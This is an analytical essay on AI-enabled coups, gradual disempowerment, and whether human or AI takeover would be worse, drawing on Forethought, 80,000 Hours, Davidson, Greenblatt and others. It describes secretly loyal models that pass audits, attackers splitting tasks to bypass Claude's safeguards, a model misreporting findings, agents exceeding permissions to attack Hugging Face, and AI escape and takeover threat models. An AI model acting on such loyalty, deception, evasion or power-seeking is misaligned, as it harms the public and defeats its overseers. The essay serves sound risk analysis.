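These routes are more dangerous in combination. Suppose the leading AI company has automated most of its research. Its chief executive used to depend on several hundred researchers, any of whom might have noticed something odd in the training data. He now gives instructions to AI systems that will carry out any lawful order, because management decided that stricter ethical rules slowed the work. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Forethought notes that this may not be illegal,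 in which case the systems would comply.

The new model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on. After a few generations, outside auditors examine the latest model. Their own AI is much weaker than the company's, and they don't have the full training records. The company also runs an audit, but the AI it uses may be loyal to the executive too.

The defence ministry then tests the systems carefully before buying them, but they can put a great deal of effort into passing the tests. The ministry also buys robots from several manufacturers to avoid depending on one, but all the manufacturers used the leading company's AI to design them.

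For some time the robots behave perfectly, and the army retires many of its human units. During a political crisis, the executive orders some of the robots to surround the parliament and the ministries, and the generals find that the rest no longer respond to them. People go on strike, but this has little effect because machines already do most of the work.

This plan has at least five requirements: a company that has automated nearly all its research, a long lead over its rivals, audits that fail, an army that depends on robots, and AI that really is loyal to the executive. These aren't independent, because a long technical lead would make it harder to audit the company and harder for the army to buy elsewhere. The chance of getting all five could therefore be well above the product of their separate probabilities, which would be about 3 per cent if each were 50 per cent.

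The first step is the easiest to block, and blocking it is much easier than disarming a loyal army. Forethought recommends that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development even after AI can do the work, and that several people review all the code. The company should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that others can tell whether someone has altered it.

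### Wealth and control of information

A small group might also become so rich that governments hardly mattered. About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI took over most of this work, much of the money would go to the AI's owners. Governments would get their revenue from a few companies and have less financial reason to keep the public healthy, educated or content.

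80,000 Hours considers whether one country or company could grow until it was richer than the rest of the world combined. To do so by growth alone, it would probably need to start with more than half of the world's output, give up gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country now has more than about a quarter of the world's output, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6 per cent. Even a country or company with a monopoly on the best AI would need a long and very disciplined effort.

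People would presumably want to stop any of this, so whoever stood to gain would have reason to confuse them. AI advisers could favour the companies that made them, perhaps because nobody had checked what their training rewarded. Lobbyists could use AI to prepare a separate campaign for each member of a legislature. In 80,000 Hours' main scenario, an American president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A council that includes one of the companies produces economic models that predict collapse, and AI assistants tell citizens who ask that the merger is in the national interest. The president quietly drops the proposal.

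80,000 Hours thinks interference of this kind probably wouldn't be enough without money or force behind it, though it admits that nobody knows how much better AI could become at persuading people. Manipulation may matter most as a way to delay opposition until the other advantages are secure.

### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how most people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and workers have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

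If machines do these jobs better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers will lose customers, and a state that insists on human soldiers may lose a war. They may have to go along with the change even if everyone involved regrets it. People would then have less money to influence the state with, and the state would have less reason to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures would reinforce each other.

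At first, people might live well on benefits or investments and continue to vote, even as AI systems made most decisions about what to build and how to apply the law. In the worst case, people would eventually be unable to afford land or energy because machines could put both to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this, since it could happen even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly.

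They support the argument with the example of states that live on oil money, which tend to depend less on their citizens and to listen to them less. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so strong enough institutions can evidently keep a state serving its people after it loses the financial reason to do so. We can't tell from Norway how institutions would cope if the police, the civil service and the army no longer needed many people either.

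Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify as either an alignment problem or human misuse, because it could happen without a disobedient AI or a malicious person. It could still lead to either kind of takeover, since the power most people lose may end up with the owners of AI or with AI systems that nobody effectively supervises. Someone worried about it might do more good by working on taxation or public institutions than on alignment audits.

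### How often coups succeed

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or more than three a year. Coups have become less common in recent decades, and they almost never happen in mature democracies. But Chile and Uruguay both had long democratic traditions when their armed forces took over in 1973.

Even a record with no successful coups would not rule out a small annual risk. Suppose 25 established democracies had each gone 60 years without one, a total of 1,500 country-years. When something hasn't happened in *n* trials, statisticians can usually be 95 per cent confident its probability is below about 3/*n*. Here that limit is 0.2 per cent a year, or roughly 4 per cent for any one country over twenty years. The true risk is probably much lower, but the record alone can't show it.

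Backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one by one, is a more common worry today. Forethought thinks AI would make it easier by improving campaign messages, tightening surveillance, and searching constantly for legal loopholes. This seems the most immediate of the dangers, because it requires neither robot soldiers nor secretly loyal AI systems. It also gives the leader the least complete control, because he still has to keep his police and officials on his side until he can replace them.

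Past coups are therefore a good guide to the risk only while armies consist of people, since mature democracies owe their good record mainly to the loyalty of their soldiers. Most of the disagreement about likelihood should be about how soon armies and governments will automate, and who will control the systems when they do.

A successful coup in one country would also fall short of human takeover, which means control over everyone. 80,000 Hours accepts that the gap between the two might be large. Forethought thinks that whoever seized the country with the best AI, currently the United States, might come to dominate the rest of the world. That would require a very large lead over countries such as China, which have nuclear weapons and strong reasons to resist. The estimated probability of a coup should therefore be higher than that of human takeover, perhaps much higher.

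### Misuse so far

No known coup has depended on AI. The clearest example of a powerful group using AI in place of skilled staff comes from espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in mainly for important decisions. The hackers broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding things that it hadn't.

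Attackers got round an AI system's safeguards by splitting their attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. Forethought had predicted that coups would pose the same problem. A system may not recognise a plot from any single request, because lobbying is legal and defenders look for software flaws just as attackers do. Forethought recommends that companies also keep logs and review them for patterns across many sessions.

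The campaign supports the claim that AI can reduce the number of people needed for a hostile operation. It is much weaker evidence that AI could remove the need for people altogether, because people still chose the targets and, according to Anthropic, a state backed the operation.

Evidence about biological weapons concerns a different kind of misuse from seizing power. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which laboratory novices tried a series of biology tasks with or without help from AI models. They found no significant effect on their main measure, whether participants completed the whole series. Hardly anyone in either group did, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it used models from mid-2025. A trial of novices is relevant to the risk from a lone terrorist, but we can learn almost nothing from it about a president or chief executive who already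 employs thousands of experts.

### Why power might stay spread out

Forethought's argument depends heavily on one group having much better AI than everyone else, which may not happen. AI that improves AI might speed up progress only a little, so that rivals catch up within months. Developers may rely less on enormous training runs and more on letting models think for longer, which would allow more companies to compete. If many people have good AI, they can use it to check the work of the powerful, spot manipulation and defend their computers. Forethought agrees that a small group would then find it hard to take over a country.

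People who already have power would also resist someone else's coup, because they would lose from it. They include legislators, generals, judges, investors, rival companies and, in a democracy, voters. 80,000 Hours thinks this is a real reason for hope, provided these people notice the coup in time. A plotter would also have to trust their own AI systems not to turn on them.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but replies that some are hard for one person to remove, such as conditions in a contract between a government and an AI company. It also thinks that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards but might act if they found themselves with a loyal army and a good excuse. This is plausible, although the leaders who have done most to dismantle democracies have often been patient.

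Others argue that the problem is hopeless rather than exaggerated. If one company gets AI far beyond anyone else's, its leaders may be able to do as they like, whatever rules exist. This objection and the hope that institutions will cope can't both be right about the same future, but if either is right, working on the problem is less valuable. An extra person achieves most if institutions can prevent a seizure of power with help but not without it, and nobody has shown how likely that is.

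Some of this work could also do harm. Forethought's own scenarios describe how a coup might go, so the fear that publicity might prompt a scramble for power applies to them too. 80,000 Hours recommends prioritizing work that a plotter couldn't easily use, such as audits and transparency, over detailed studies of how to take over. It also warns that a safeguard against one group may help another. For example, closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it could give officials the access they need to do so themselves.

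### The rules in late 2026

When Forethought published its report, no law required AI companies to disclose what their unreleased models could do. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, now requires some disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and give the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and financial damage, so a bloodless seizure of power might not count.

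The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which is a large gap for people worried about robot armies.

A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, in place since 2012, calls for human judgement over the use of force, but the department's leaders can rewrite it because it is their own policy. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act limits how many military robots one person may command, or requires armies to buy from companies whose AI comes from different developers. Treason and armed rebellion are crimes almost everywhere, but courts have always relied on armed people to enforce the law against anyone else who is armed.

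## Whether human takeover would be worse than AI takeover

How much effort should go into preventing human takeover depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. People who studied advanced AI long assumed that AI takeover would be far worse. Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's study of coups, described their reasoning to 80,000 Hours in April 2025. They expected an AI that took over to have completely alien values, so nothing worthwhile would come of the future even if humans survived, and many doubted that humans would. A human dictator, they thought, could satisfy his selfish desires with a small part of the universe and might use the rest for something good.

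Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, had questioned this assumption three months earlier. He published the piece as a rough research note and concluded by only "leaning towards" the view that AI takeover would be less bad. In episode *46* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), he still ranked AI takeover as the more important risk, with AI-enabled coups perhaps second. He put coups first only after allowing for how few people work on them. These positions are compatible because a risk's importance depends on its likelihood as well as its severity, and a coup may affect only one country.

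### Why an AI might rule better than a person

Davidson observes that people fall well short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are mostly patient, honest and unselfish. He thinks training explains the difference. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors, so we inherited a strong instinct to be selfish when we can get away with it. Other people punish some of our bad behaviour as we grow up, but they can't see our thoughts or watch us all the time. An AI model is first trained on text that people wrote, which includes plenty of nastiness. But its developers then reward it for being helpful and kind, and they can monitor its behaviour and much of its reasoning.

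He doesn't conclude that AI systems won't seek power, and he worries that developers will increasingly reward very capable systems for only seeming to do good work. The agents that knowingly exceeded their permissions to attack Hugging Face are some evidence for that worry.

On LessWrong, one commenter objected that models' niceness is only an act, since the same model can play a cruel character when prompted and nobody knows what lies behind either performance. Another replied that someone who plays a part in every relevant situation has become that character. That is a fair point about everyday use, but nobody has seen how a model behaves when it has absolute power, which is the situation that matters here.

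### The ones who would actually take over

Most people would never take over the world even if they could, and many AI systems might not either. The useful comparison is therefore between the people and the AI systems that would, and both are probably worse than average for their kind.

Suppose we could score how good everyone's values are. People's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. For AI, the average is 60 but the standard deviation is 30, because we know much less about what values it will have. Anyone who scores below 30 will seize power if they get the chance.

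For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a threshold *t* is

$$\mu-\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of the curve to the left of it. For people, *z* is −2 and φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*) is about 2.37, so those who would seize power average 50 − 24 = 26. For AI, *z* is −1 and the fraction is about 1.53, which gives an average of 60 − 46 = 14. The AI average is therefore twelve points lower than the human one among those that would seize power, although it is ten points higher overall. In a graph of this kind that Davidson drew, the AI that seized power also did worse than the human.

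The human curve shows actual differences between people, whereas the AI curve mostly represents our uncertainty, since a company may run millions of copies of one model with much the same values.

The human curve could also have a longer tail at the bad end than a bell curve has. Davidson expects would-be rulers to be self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and cold manipulativeness. If the tail held enough terrible rulers to bring the human average below 14, AI takeover would be the better outcome even in this example. But he also notes that such people often mistreat others to get something, and a ruler who already has everything has less reason to.

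It also matters how the human gets hold of the AI. One LessWrong commenter was most worried about theft, because anyone able to steal a leading model must be willing to infiltrate a large company or a government. With good security, the people in a position to take over would mostly be those who already run AI companies or countries, who may not be especially good people but are a different group from successful thieves.

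### Disobedience as evidence of bad values

Davidson doubts his own graph for a more basic reason. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its ultimate goals are than on whether it respects the law, other people's property and their right to decide for themselves. The elderly woman's assistant might lock her out of her bank account because it cares about her and thinks her nephew is robbing her. The assistant would be seriously disobedient even though its values might be quite good.

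An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Some researchers think corrigibility is especially hard to train into an AI, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. If they are right, training could give an AI fairly good values without making it corrigible. Davidson therefore thinks a takeover should lower our opinion of the AI's values only moderately.

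Suppose the same proportions seize power as in the example, about 2 per cent of people and 16 per cent of AIs, but they are the ones with the least restraint rather than the worst values. If restraint and good values are perfectly correlated, the result doesn't change. If the correlation is weaker, the drop in the average score is proportionally smaller.

| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average human who takes over | Average AI that takes over |
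|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 14 |
| 0.45 | 39 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 46 |
| 0 | 50 | 60 |

With these invented numbers, AI takeover is less bad whenever the correlation is below about 0.45. The correlation could also be higher for people than for AI. A person who takes over the world has probably betrayed many others to do it, which reveals a lot about his character. If the correlation were 0.8 for people, the human who took over would average 31, and AI takeover would be less bad unless the correlation for AI was above about 0.6.

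No one has measured either correlation, but the one for AI is probably fairly high, because developers use much the same methods to teach obedience and good values. Whatever causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail too. In the LessWrong version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson accepts that an AI takeover would be evidence of failure at both. He adds that a human is less likely than an AI to have very alien values, which could leave the future with nothing of worth.

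One commenter developed this objection by distinguishing worlds where alignment is easy from worlds where it is hard. If alignment is easy, few AIs take over, and those that do probably have good values. Most AI takeovers would happen in the hard worlds, because nobody there managed to give the AIs the right values. So if an AI did take over, we should expect it to have the wrong values.

Another commenter pointed out that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should care most about cases where alignment would otherwise narrowly fail, because an extra researcher is most likely to change the outcome there. An AI that developers had almost aligned would be more likely to keep some human values, so the takeovers that extra research prevents may be milder than average. This slightly weakens the case for alignment research, even for someone who thinks the typical AI takeover would be a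 disaster.

### Alien aims and ordinary ambition

Davidson doesn't expect AI to care about anything very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and machines both learn, and that developers will mostly succeed in getting AI to pursue the good ones. Commenters replied that trained networks have often learned the wrong goal. In one example, a system meant to find tumours in medical images learned to find rulers instead. This seems to partly support Davidson, since researchers could work out what the system was detecting, and a ruler is a familiar concept. But understanding an AI's goal would not make the outcome any better if the goal were worthless.

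Davidson's own note raises what seems a more serious problem. Much of the training for future systems may consist of long tasks, such as writing software or playing games, that a program scores. This would encourage habits such as making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. These are good habits in an engineer, but an AI ruler with little else to guide it might use the future for something with almost no value to people. Davidson still expects some kindness to survive from other parts of training, and he doesn't expect selfishness or cruelty unless a badly designed score rewards them by accident.

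The Hugging Face attackers, which were set on passing a test, are a better example of this worry than of cruelty or alien values. If an AI like that took over, it might leave people very little without ever wishing them harm.

Davidson expects AI systems that counsel or teach people to get a lot of training in kindness, while those that design engines or manage warehouses might get very little. He suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company, where it has to deal with colleagues and customers and someone occasionally checks how it treated them. Such training might make AI takeover less likely, and less bad if it happened anyway.

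He also expects an AI able to take over to be too clever to make the catastrophic mistakes a human ruler might make, such as mishandling a threat or allowing a technology that could destroy civilisation. He thinks this difference is very important, but concedes that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well. The AI's advantage would therefore mostly be limited to cases where the human ruler was too vain or suspicious to take that advice.

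### What rulers want from other people

One advantage of a human ruler over an AI is that even a cruel human would have a reason to keep some people alive. A LessWrong commenter argued that most of what people want once they are fed and housed involves other people, such as someone's love, a crowd's admiration, or even everyone's fear.

Another commenter doubted that this would protect us, because conquerors have always needed soldiers, workers and friends, and we have never seen what one would do if he needed nobody. A conqueror with advanced AI could replace the people around him with machines that were funnier, better looking and more loyal. The commenter thought it plausible that Hitler, with that power, would have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The first commenter expected most people to keep preferring human company, and thought that even a few survivors living in misery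 would be much better than none, because their descendants might one day have better lives.

Wanting other people around can also make a ruler cruel. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge. An AI that didn't care about us would have no reason to keep us alive to torment us. If he is right, the worst human takeover could be worse than an empty universe, so someone who gives great weight to extreme suffering should fear human rulers more than they would based on the average scores alone.

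One commenter thought distance would limit the harm, since few tyrants have strong views about what happens in other galaxies. The places a dictator saw for himself might be dreadful while the rest of the universe was fairly pleasant. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to collect all the energy they could reach, leaving none for anyone else. This would be a very large waste, though nobody out there would suffer.

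### Whether people would survive an AI takeover

Much of the traditional case against AI takeover depends on the risk of extinction. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, MacAskill put the chance that humanity outlasts the century after an AI takeover at more than half, and perhaps 80 per cent or higher. His reason is that, by his figures, current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and keeping the species alive would take a small fraction of that. It would be enough for a few of the AIs in control to care about us a little, whether out of nostalgia, to keep a promise or because they wanted to study us.

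His critic in that thread thought extinction was more likely, and *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to us would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth. Both sides largely agree about that case. Factories and power stations that grew without limit would eventually boil the oceans or take the planet apart, which would kill us even if the AI didn't hate us. They disagree about whether AI would be completely indifferent.

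MacAskill recommends Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, as probably the best thing written on the subject. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control.

He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AI would have at least a small motive to keep us alive. It might care about us a little, or expect to meet aliens who would reward it for our survival. In about a fifth of cases a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing one another and none could risk slowing down. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care about us much more than a little, he puts the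 chance that industrial expansion wipes us out at 15 per cent.

He adds 4 per cent for AI that actively wants to kill or transform us, and 5 per cent for deaths in the takeover itself, which might include a deliberate pandemic. This brings his estimate of the chance of extinction to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so overall about half of people would die. He also counts some fates besides ordinary death, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent until they become someone else.

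A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to keep people alive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader thought that alignment good enough to make an AI value actual human beings would also prevent a takeover. Partly successful alignment would more likely produce an AI that kept crude simulated people to praise it all day. If we replace Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 15 and keep the rest of his reasoning, most people would probably die in an AI takeover.

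Other critics thought an outcome in the middle was unlikely. One compared AI takeover to fatal plane crashes, about half of which kill everybody on board and few of which kill close to half the passengers. The critic argued that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, so the AI would either lose or kill everyone, and expected about 89 per cent of people to die if AI took over. Greenblatt's average of 50 per cent is compatible with the comparison, because an even chance of everyone or nobody dying has the same average.

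Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, and these percentages are considered guesses at best. He thinks moderate disagreements about them shouldn't change what most people do, because humanity would lose control of the future either way. That seems right for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, but much less so for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Half the world's population is about four billion people, and most human takeovers would probably kill far fewer. Judged by deaths, AI takeover looks clearly worse, even if the AI would go on to run things rather well.

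### How long each kind of rule would last

Hutchinson treated extinction as a clear example of an event whose effects don't fade. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50 per cent, there would be a one in four chance that our part of the universe stays empty.

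After an AI takeover, the AI would probably build its own civilisation rather than leave our part of the universe empty. Anyone who says the takeover would be bad in the long run therefore has to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill thinks many readers will believe this, and he doesn't object. But he sees no good reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge whether one human regime would leave a better distant future than another.

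So far, even the worst human regimes have ended. Dictators die, their heirs have different goals, and their officials sometimes turn on them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that even the Chinese Communist Party still needs soldiers and workers whom obedient machines could one day replace.

MacAskill describes how a ruler could then make his regime last. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A regime that wanted to preserve a set of rules rather than a ruler could have an AI enforce a constitution and store copies of that AI in many places. If the working copy began to interpret the rules differently as it learned, the regime could reload the original and check the working copy against it.

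The people living under such a regime might not even want to rebel. MacAskill expects most minds in that future to be AI systems whose preferences are chosen by their designers, and he thinks parents or governments could eventually choose the preferences of biological children too. A regime wouldn't need secret police if its population were designed to love its leader. Even without a dictator, true believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their political or religious views.

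All this assumes extremely advanced technology, and a regime would also have to deal with rival countries and unforeseen inventions. MacAskill isn't confident that any of it will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter. He guesses that events this century will settle about a third of the current uncertainty about how good the future will be. He thinks most of that third comes from things other than extinction or AI takeover.

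An AI ruler would have many of these advantages from the start, because software doesn't age and is easy to copy. A human would have to acquire them, and until he did, he could die or change his mind. One LessWrong commenter thought this made all but the very worst human takeovers easier to recover from than most AI takeovers. Another replied that a new dictator would ask his AI how to secure his position, and the first agreed that the AI might make him immortal. So a human takeover may be easier to recover from only until that technology arrives, which could be a few years after he seizes power if AI greatly speeds up research.

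A human regime could also end sooner than the ruler expects. Davidson told AXRP that a president who staged a coup with secretly misaligned AI would make it easier for that AI to replace him.

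## How success or failure at alignment changes the danger from people

Successful alignment research could help a president who plans a coup with AI, because a misaligned AI may take the country for itself instead of serving him. Some critics conclude that the research helps the wrong people. Its defenders reply that an AI nobody can control won't protect people from tyranny, since it may end up ruling them itself. If either side is right, we need to consider how work on misalignment affects the danger of human misuse, and vice versa.

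### Whether unreliable AI deters dictators

*The Alignment Trap*, an online essay, argues that whatever makes an AI system safe for its owner also makes it a better tool for controlling everyone else. It draws its examples from twentieth-century dictatorships. Stalin could never be sure what his subordinates thought. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informants who made mistakes or changed sides. Soviet officials couldn't process information fast enough to run an economy. Obedient AI could remove all these limits. The essay also argues that controllable AI is easier to sell, so safety research attracts investment and brings dangerous systems sooner. It suggests that slowing AI down might be wiser than trying to make it safe, and that researchers should consider keeping their alignment work private.

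*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition. It adds that it would make little difference if a democracy built the system first, because the official in charge of training it could decide to seize power.

Unreliable AI might deter a dictator whom obedient AI would help, but only if he knows it is unreliable and is cautious enough to care. A misaligned system that behaves well until it can win gives him no warning, and people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death. In the comments on *The Alignment Trap*, one reader doubted that unsolved problems with obedience would do much to stop people building more powerful AI. Another expected many developers to carry on unless they saw extremely obvious evidence that their systems were scheming. This fits OpenAI's conduct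 before the Hugging Face attack, when it restarted its tests soon after agents had broken into one of its own systems. A plotter risks more on a single attempt than a company does on a test, so he may be more careful, but he also has fewer people who could tell him to stop.

Unreliable AI could also stop a would-be dictator, who would struggle to hold a capital with robots that ignore one order in twenty. This protection lasts only while AI is too unreliable to use in a coup and too weak to seize power for itself. Once a misaligned system is strong enough to take over, the public gains nothing if the system turns against the plotter.

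### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a choice between two catastrophes, which they call the AGI alignment dilemma. Misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, while aligned AGI does what its operators want. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a group with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI might have far more power than any present technology can give. The group could seize control secretly or manipulate people into accepting it as their government.

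Misuse may also remain a danger for longer than misalignment. Once people know how to align AI and reliably do so, the risk of misalignment should fall close to zero. But the risk of misuse continues as long as the aligned systems exist, because good operators can change their minds or hand control to bad ones.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had argued that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, would be easier to align than other kinds of AI. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, agreed, but thought that this would probably make the world less safe, because malicious people would also find the agents easier to control. He weighed the benefits that well-aligned systems might bring, such as cancer detection, against harms such as cyberattacks and more surveillance, and judged that the harms were greater.

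Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum should have compared how likely each item on the list is with alignment and how likely it is with ordinary progress alone. Surveillance and cancer detection depend on better computer vision and language models, which will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment. Yum had also left out the main thing alignment is supposed to prevent, a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He had argued that misaligned systems often do harmless things, such as a virtual assistant giving useless answers about where to find cheese. People who worry about misalignment are worried about agents that competently do what nobody intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a much closer example of this than the virtual assistant.

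Kirk-Giannini seems right about the comparison, but his reply shows only that Yum hasn't established his conclusion, which could still be true. Alignment research does harm overall if it increases the expected harm from misuse by more than it reduces the expected harm from misalignment, and neither philosopher tries to estimate these amounts.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also deny that aligned AI must be dangerous by definition. An AI system is always aligned with someone, whether one person, a company or a larger group, and everyone else has reason to worry because the system gives their interests no weight. But the group could in principle include everyone whose interests matter morally, and then the system wouldn't threaten anyone. This leaves open how to build such a system and how to stop somebody retraining it.

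Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A system with static alignment shares its operators' current goals, while one with dynamic alignment adapts as those goals change. A dictator whose plans take years and change often needs dynamic alignment. Static alignment would make long plots harder, but it could become misalignment once people's goals changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current methods produce.

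Alignment can also be partial. With luck, a system could be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a dictator's long-term plans. It could also be aligned just enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be liable to take over later. For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a trade-off whose size depends on the methods people use, rather than an inescapable dilemma.

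### Which methods help the wrong people

The most common alignment methods train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to score answers by those preferences, and the scores guide further training of the first. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with an AI's judgements, based on written principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assess these and several other approaches.

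| Method | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Rewards the behaviour that trainers prefer | Raises the risk, because the trainers can prefer anything |
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest, for example | Raises the risk, because the same method can make it less honest |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Little direct increase, and it may block some misuse |
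| AI control | Limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned | Promising, though hard to do without other drawbacks |

Developers usually use feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also benefit criminals, and only harmlessness hinders them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be far less dangerous, even if it hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are also fragile. Users exploit conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness to get around them, and a tiny amount of further training can undo much of what the original training achieved. When Anthropic's researchers introduced constitutional AI in 2022, they acknowledged that the method would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

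How someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can type a question can try to trick it. Training it further requires the developer's permission or a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and altering its internal activity requires the weights or a job at the company. The developers, or anyone who can give them orders, therefore have the most control over the model and the least need to trick it. This matters more for a coup than for terrorism, because someone plotting a coup may own the company or run the government that regulates it.

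Some features that people value for safety also make misuse easier. Someone who gains control of a corrigible system can "correct" it to serve him. Making a system less of an independent agent should reduce the risk that it takes over, but it also removes any ability to resist a bad owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a superhuman AI with a lasting goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, but an AI that can resist its owner could also do so for bad reasons.

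They looked at only a few methods and didn't measure any of these effects. They also don't want to abandon alignment, which they think could be worth pursuing even if every method raised the risk of misuse. They would like more research on ways to prevent AI takeover that don't give anyone fine-grained control over what AI does, and they want technical papers to include a short assessment of how people could misuse the results.

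A commenter on *The Alignment Trap* similarly thought that demonstrating the dangers of AI should do little to help a dictator and might frighten him, and that AI control seemed less worrying than alignment. Control could still help a plotter use an AI he doesn't trust, but it often relies on people to check what the AI is doing. He can't let many people see that, because most of them would oppose him. A company with nothing to hide can use these methods much more easily.

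### A censor's toolkit

Governments and companies already use alignment methods to control what people can find out. In *Position*, a paper for a major machine-learning conference, Ball and Hackemann (2026) collect examples from each stage of building and running a model. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it.

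Since August 2023, China has required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". To comply, developers use the same techniques that stop other chatbots from explaining how to make a bomb. They filter politically sensitive material out of the training data. The regulator reportedly makes them prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies also appear to check answers as models produce them. Journalists at the Financial Times saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

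The censorship can spread without anyone intending it. Western models also withhold some information when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training has already been censored.

Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with. Ball and Hackemann report that the later changes apparently came from its system prompt, which is very easy to edit. One instruction was to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok went on to praise Hitler. The episode is partly a warning about crude methods. It also gives some support to critics of alignment research, because a more skilful attempt to change a model's politics might go unnoticed.

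Ball and Hackemann still oppose stopping alignment research. They point to reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, and they expect criminals and terrorists to find a model without safeguards much more useful. They also think alignment will become more important as AI acts with less supervision, and critical if AGI arrives. As remedies, they propose tests that reveal suppressed information without the developer's cooperation, disclosure of training methods to independent auditors, and enough competing models that users can switch.

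They consider that a libertarian might want alignment research to stop, and might welcome jailbreaks as a way around censorship, much as people in repressive countries use VPNs to reach blocked websites. They also consider the opposing view that the danger is exaggerated, since governments can censor AI without alignment methods. China, for instance, keeps Western models out.

The second view is somewhat persuasive about what further research would add. Authoritarian governments controlled newspapers and search engines long before chatbots existed, and blocking a list of keywords takes little alignment research. The Chinese examples show that people will use these methods for repression, but not how much more repression the next improvement would allow, which is the comparison Kirk-Giannini asks for.

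### Whether alignment has to come first

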